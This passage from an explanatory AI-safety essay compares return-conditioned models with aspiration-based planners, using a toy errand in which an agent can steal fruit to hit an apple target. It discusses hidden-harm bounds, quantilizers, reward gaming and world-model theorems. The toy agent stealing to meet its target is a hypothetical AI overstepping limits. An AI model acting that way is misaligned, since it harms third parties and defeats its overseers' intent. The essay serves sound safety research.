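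This would help with a market that might be closed more often than it appears from the log. It could also help with the trees, but only if at least one plausible explanation includes them and the definition of harm covers taking the fruit. The planner would also lose options whenever they looked dangerous under a plausible explanation. If nobody had ever bought six apples, an explanation in which the merchant's larger lots were spoiled could fit the log perfectly, and the program might block the honest plan until somebody tried a larger lot.

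## Which guarantee is stronger, and under what conditions

Which guarantee is more useful depends on the task, because they cover different quantities. The data rule limits hidden harm to $1/q$ times the average in the records, but it doesn't ensure the return when chance affects the outcome. The planner's theorem ensures the average return if the world model is correct, but it limits harm only if the goal or the criterion includes that harm.

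| Test | Return-conditioned model | Aspiration-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Harms nobody listed | At most $1/q$ times the average in the data | No limit |
| Expected thefts in ten errands | 0.55, with a bound of 1.36 | Anywhere from 0 to 10, depending on the world model, the criterion and how strictly the agent applies it |
| Target missing from the data | No bound | Correct average, if the target is feasible |
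| Checks before use | Reading the records, testing the network | Proving results about the algorithm, auditing the world model and criterion |

### Harms that nobody listed

Suppose the designer doesn't know that buying six apples empties the merchant's stall and leaves late customers with none. No traveller in the log bought six, so the average harm to late customers in the log is zero, and so is the bound on that harm for a model that copies the log. The planner's honest plan buys six on one trip in ten. Its theorem still holds, because it covers only the number of apples.

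But the data rule's guarantee is never better than the behaviour in the log. If a designer can't accept theft on 5% of trips, a bound of 5.52% doesn't help. Filtering sometimes removes harm. If half the thieves had been caught and come home with nothing, the model's theft rate would fall to 2.8%. The designer can't count on this for a harm nobody has identified, whereas a planner whose goal includes missing fruit never steals.

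*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* gives a more precise account of how far filtering moves a policy. Let $\pi_0$ be the recorded behaviour in some situation and $\pi$ the behaviour that imitates only the successes. The paper measures the change by the $\chi^2$ divergence,

$$\chi^2=\sum_a \pi_0(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}-1\right)^2,$$

and proves that it equals the relative gain in the success rate from changing that one decision. In the errand it is 0.00058, so the chance of exactly three apples rises from 90.50% to 90.55%.

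A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, turns this number into another limit on hidden harm. For any cost $c$ between 0 and 1 that depends only on the recorded situation and the action,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]\;\le\;\tfrac12\sqrt{\chi^2}\approx 0.012.$$

The chance of any such harm on a single errand can rise by at most 1.2 percentage points. For a harm that travellers cause once in a million trips, the $1/q$ bound is far tighter and caps the rate at about 1.1 in a million. Neither bound applies if travellers picked fruit only when they saw a sign on the gate, because the log doesn't record the sign that made picking harmless.

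### Ten errands in a row

Suppose an agent runs the errand ten times with a total target of 30 apples. If the designer asks the return-conditioned model for three apples each morning, it commits an average of 0.55 thefts and brings home an average of 27.2 apples over the ten errands. The $1/q$ bound, applied to each errand separately, also gives a total of 0.55 thefts.

The bound is looser if the designer treats the ten errands as one task. Nobody in the log got more than three apples from a trip, so ten independent trips reach 30 only if all of them succeed, which has probability $0.905^{10}$, or 0.37. The bound therefore multiplies the travellers' average of 0.5 thefts by $1/0.37$, or about 2.7, and allows 1.36 thefts. Over 100 errands the factor is about 21,600, and the bound allows more thefts than there are trips, although the model would steal only about 5.5 times.

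Some harms do grow by the full factor. If the neighbour gives up his orchard only after ten thefts in a row, he is 2.7 times as likely to give it up with the model as with the travellers.

A single request for 30 also creates a practical problem. The program subtracts apples from the target as they arrive, so after one closed market the remaining trips would have to average more than three apples. The log contains no such case, but the agent finds the market closed at least once in 63% of runs.

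The planner averages exactly 30 apples if its world model is correct, however many errands it runs. If the model includes the fruit and the planner strictly minimizes how much of it goes missing, it never steals. With the soft minimum from the earlier example, it steals about 0.5 times, only slightly less often than under the data rule. If the model leaves out the fruit and the planner picks the policy with the lowest variance, it steals ten times.

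An average of 30 still allows a wide spread. The honest plan has a variance of 1.8 per errand, so its standard deviation over ten errands is about 4.2 apples. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes planning methods for users who care about the return of each run. These methods can minimize the expected amount by which the return misses an exact value or falls outside an interval.

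A planner that keeps a running total can buy three apples a day, and six on the next open day for each day it found the market closed. Without stealing, it brings home exactly 30 in about 89% of runs, compared with 37% for the return-conditioned model. But the more tightly a user specifies the return, the fewer honest plans remain. Only stealing on every trip guarantees 30, so a planner that strictly minimized the expected miss would steal on all ten.

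Neither guarantee extends to agents that the first agent might build. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that quantilizers have no special reason to preserve their own algorithm when they improve themselves or create a successor.

### Targets that are rare or missing in the data

A planner asked for an average of four apples can go to the market and buy six on 48% of open days. No single trip can bring home four, so the return-conditioned model has no record of such a trip and its bound no longer applies.

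High targets also limit which harmful policies a planner can use. The orchard yields only three apples, so a policy that averages five can steal on at most one trip in six. If the largest returns came from harmful actions, a high target would instead leave fewer harmless policies to choose from.

The data rule's bound weakens in proportion to the target's rarity. If one traveller in 1,000 had brought home six apples, requesting six would allow 1,000 times the average harm. *Embedded Agency* compares the strictness of a quantilizer's filter to a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the errand, as the filter narrows from the top half of the log to the top 5%, someone counting only apples would see the quantilizer's average rise steadily from 2.73 to 3, and would miss the rise in its theft rate from 10% to 100%.

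*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes discrepancies between requested and achieved returns, and proves a further theorem relating the two for the Constrained Decision Transformer when both rewards and safety costs are continuous. The theorem needs assumptions about the probability density of returns in the recorded behaviour, so a designer still has to know something about how the data cover the target.

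### What people can check before use

An auditor who reads 60 random trips from the log has a 95% chance of seeing at least one theft. Finding a harm that occurs in one trip in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trips. The auditor needn't have thought of theft beforehand, because the log records the visits to the orchard. Auditing a world model without trees is harder, because the auditor has to notice that something is missing.

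A clean log doesn't guarantee that the network will follow it. A useful check is the $\chi^2$ divergence between the trained policy and a policy that imitates all the records. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* points out that computing it requires no new trips, only the probabilities that both models give to actions in situations from the successful records. For the errand, the divergence should be close to 0.00058. A much larger value would mean that the network had departed from the filtered log.

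The planner's theorem holds for every task that meets its assumptions, so people need to check the decision algorithm only once. But they still have to check the world model for each new task, so the planner is easier to audit only where people understand the environment well.

### Whether a capable agent needs a world model anyway

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, whether or not anyone built a world model into it. This challenges the assumption, made so far in this comparison, that only the planner needs a world model.

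Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state and always takes the same action given the same history and goal.
- The agent can pursue goals made of up to $n$ steps in sequence, including goals that offer a choice between several sequences.
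- For each of these goals, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

An observer who sees only which actions the agent takes can then estimate the probability $P$ of any transition with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses either-or goals that work like bets. Suppose the agent must visit the market 20 times and can succeed in two ways. If it rings a bell first, the market must be open on at most $k$ of the visits. If it doesn't, the market must be open on more than $k$. A capable agent chooses whichever is more likely. With $k=17$ it doesn't ring the bell, because the market has a 68% chance of being open on more than 17 visits. With $k=18$ it rings the bell, because the market has a 61% chance of being open on at most 18. We can infer from where it switches that the market is open about nine times in ten.

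For goals of up to 101 steps and a failure rate of 10%, the theorem guarantees an estimate within 0.045 of the market's probability of 0.9. For rare events, the error can be large compared with the probability. If something happens once in 1,000 trips, the formula allows an error of about 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals involve only the next state need not have learned any of these probabilities.

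Experiments with 20 states and 5 actions recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that completely failed at some goals, as long as they did well on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for average performance on a specific set of test goals. It adds that the recovered model describes what the agent's actions lead to, but doesn't generally identify which part of a situation causes another.

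### What the theorem implies for return-conditioned models

A return-conditioned model that reaches many different returns is not necessarily general enough for the theorem to apply. Imagine a second town where the market opens on only 45% of days and travellers raid the orchard on 2.6% of trips. A model trained there and told to get three apples steals on

$$\frac{0.0256}{0.0256+0.9744\times0.45}\approx 5.52\%$$

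of its trips, the same rate as in the first town. Told to get none, both models go to the market every time. They act identically for every return in their data, so no observer could tell from their actions that the market opens twice as often in one town. Their behaviour combines the travellers' habits with the market's probability, and the observer can't separate the two.

We could learn more from a model that reliably produced the *average* it was asked for. If it goes to the market and averages four apples, it must buy six with probability $\frac{4}{3m}-1$, where $m$ is the chance that the market is open. An observer who sees how often it buys six can work out $m$. But even a model that achieved every feasible average need not contain any information about the neighbour's trees, because they don't affect how many apples it brings home.

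*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an even narrower agent, optimal for a single reward function. That agent's policy does not contain full information about the environment. A model that can reach many target returns for one reward function lies between this agent and the general agents of Richens and colleagues.

Decision Transformers can also choose their actions at random, which the original theorem excludes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents if their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing. The extension also covers agents that see only part of the state, provided the goals concern the true state. If the goals concern only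 what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without a model of the underlying world.

The theorem therefore reduces the difference between the rules but does not remove it. A return-conditioned model that became general enough would depend on an internal world model, which could be wrong and would be harder to inspect than a planner's. But Richens and colleagues stress that their result shows only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent plans with it. Two agents with the same knowledge of the market and the orchard can still choose differently, one by how often travellers went to each and the other by how much fruit goes missing.

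Richens and colleagues suggest using the same theorem to extract a world model from a capable agent, then using that model to verify the safety of plans. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the theorem's premise is realistic. They prove that for a non-optimal agent that responds only to the current state and goal, no upper bound on the failure rate below 100% holds for all goals of unlimited length.

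They instead certify one transition at a time. Their algorithm asks the agent to choose between goals that require a transition exactly $r$ times and exactly $r+1$ times in $n$ attempts, and records where its choice switches. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most $\delta$, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P).$$

With the same figures as before, this locates the market's probability to within 0.017 instead of 0.045.

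Lu and colleagues' algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices agree with it. For the market, a designer could use the probability estimated from the log, but somebody has to list each transition to be checked. If nobody lists the transitions involving the trees, the method could certify everything the agent knows about the market without revealing the omission.

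### The objection that caution costs too much

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) discuss satisficers and quantilizers as ways to stop an agent from gaming its reward even when people can't detect the bad behaviour in training. They expect these methods to reduce performance significantly, because the methods restrict the agent's planning and execution whether or not a task is dangerous. They therefore don't expect the methods to be worth using, even if they work.

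The objection was raised without mention of return-conditioned models or aspiration-based planners, but it applies to any agent that stops at a modest target. In the errand, the agent averages three apples when it could have averaged 5.4. The shortfall doesn't matter to a person who wants three apples, but a similar one would matter a great deal to someone who wants the most effective drug or the fastest program. A developer who accepts less may lose customers to one who doesn't.

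*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* proves that exactly imitating successes never lowers the success rate, which supports the data rule. The paper argues that the method fails by changing behaviour too little. In its example, one lever succeeds with probability 0.495 and another with 0.505, and the recorded behaviour pulls each half the time. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1% of the way to the best policy's 0.505.

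Much of the objection still stands after this reply, since a method that hardly improves on its data can't compete with one that does. The errand shows why someone might accept that loss. The surest way to get exactly three apples is to steal every time, so the model steals rarely because it doesn't improve much on its data. Raising the threshold for success can bring larger gains, but the paper warns that the new threshold may no longer match the true objective. Raising it also lowers $q$, which loosens the bound on hidden harm.

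Supporters of the planner reply instead that their agent considers every feasible total, including the maximum, so the design doesn't restrict its ability to plan. The user decides how much return to give up when setting the target, and can raise the target when the task seems safe. Dima and colleagues add that a task whose overall goal is to maximize something can still contain targets. For example, a company that wants the highest profit may still need a set number of parts delivered by Friday.

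This is a better answer to the objection that the restriction is uniform than to the concern about competition. As the target return approaches the maximum, the performance loss disappears, but so does the freedom to choose a safer policy. The planner also needs a usable world model, and for many valuable tasks nobody has one.

Shah and colleagues favour safety measures that developers can quickly add to existing training methods, because they think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. The data rule fits this preference much better than the planner's criterion does. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* lists several current uses of the same principle, including fine-tuning language models on their own high-scoring answers. The training of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, uses such filtering to help stabilize reinforcement learning, and some robot systems learn from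 attempts that an automatic detector marked as successful.

These systems show that imitating successes is practical at scale, but they are weak evidence that it is safe under a modest target. They select for success instead of a chosen return, and their developers often combine the filter with training that maximizes reward. One of the data rule's problems largely disappears in text generation. Adding a word to a sentence has a deterministic result, so a model that imitates successful answers doesn't also need lucky outcomes to succeed.

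No system outside research in 2025 or 2026 seems to choose its actions by an aspiration-based planner's rule or to use a modest target return as a safety measure. Shah and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had not tested most methods of limited optimization in frontier AI systems. They named one exception, training an agent only on short-term consequences and on an overseer's approval of its plans, which differs from both rules.

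*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) brings a data-trained model closer to the planner's definition of success. It judges an action by whether its estimated *expected* return is close to the target, because the return of a single run also varies by chance. It counts a target as feasible only if the value of some available action can match it or come arbitrarily close. In the errand, this rule also favours theft, because the orchard's value is exactly three, while the market's value, judged by what travellers did there, is 2.7.

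No published experiment seems to compare the two rules directly. Dima and colleagues' simulations tested how quickly their algorithm finds reference policies and did not include a return-conditioned model. A fair comparison would give both agents the same records, let the planner learn its world model from them, and set targets so that both achieve the same average return. The researchers would then count harms they had not mentioned to either designer, and repeat the test with targets that are common in, rare in, and absent from the records.
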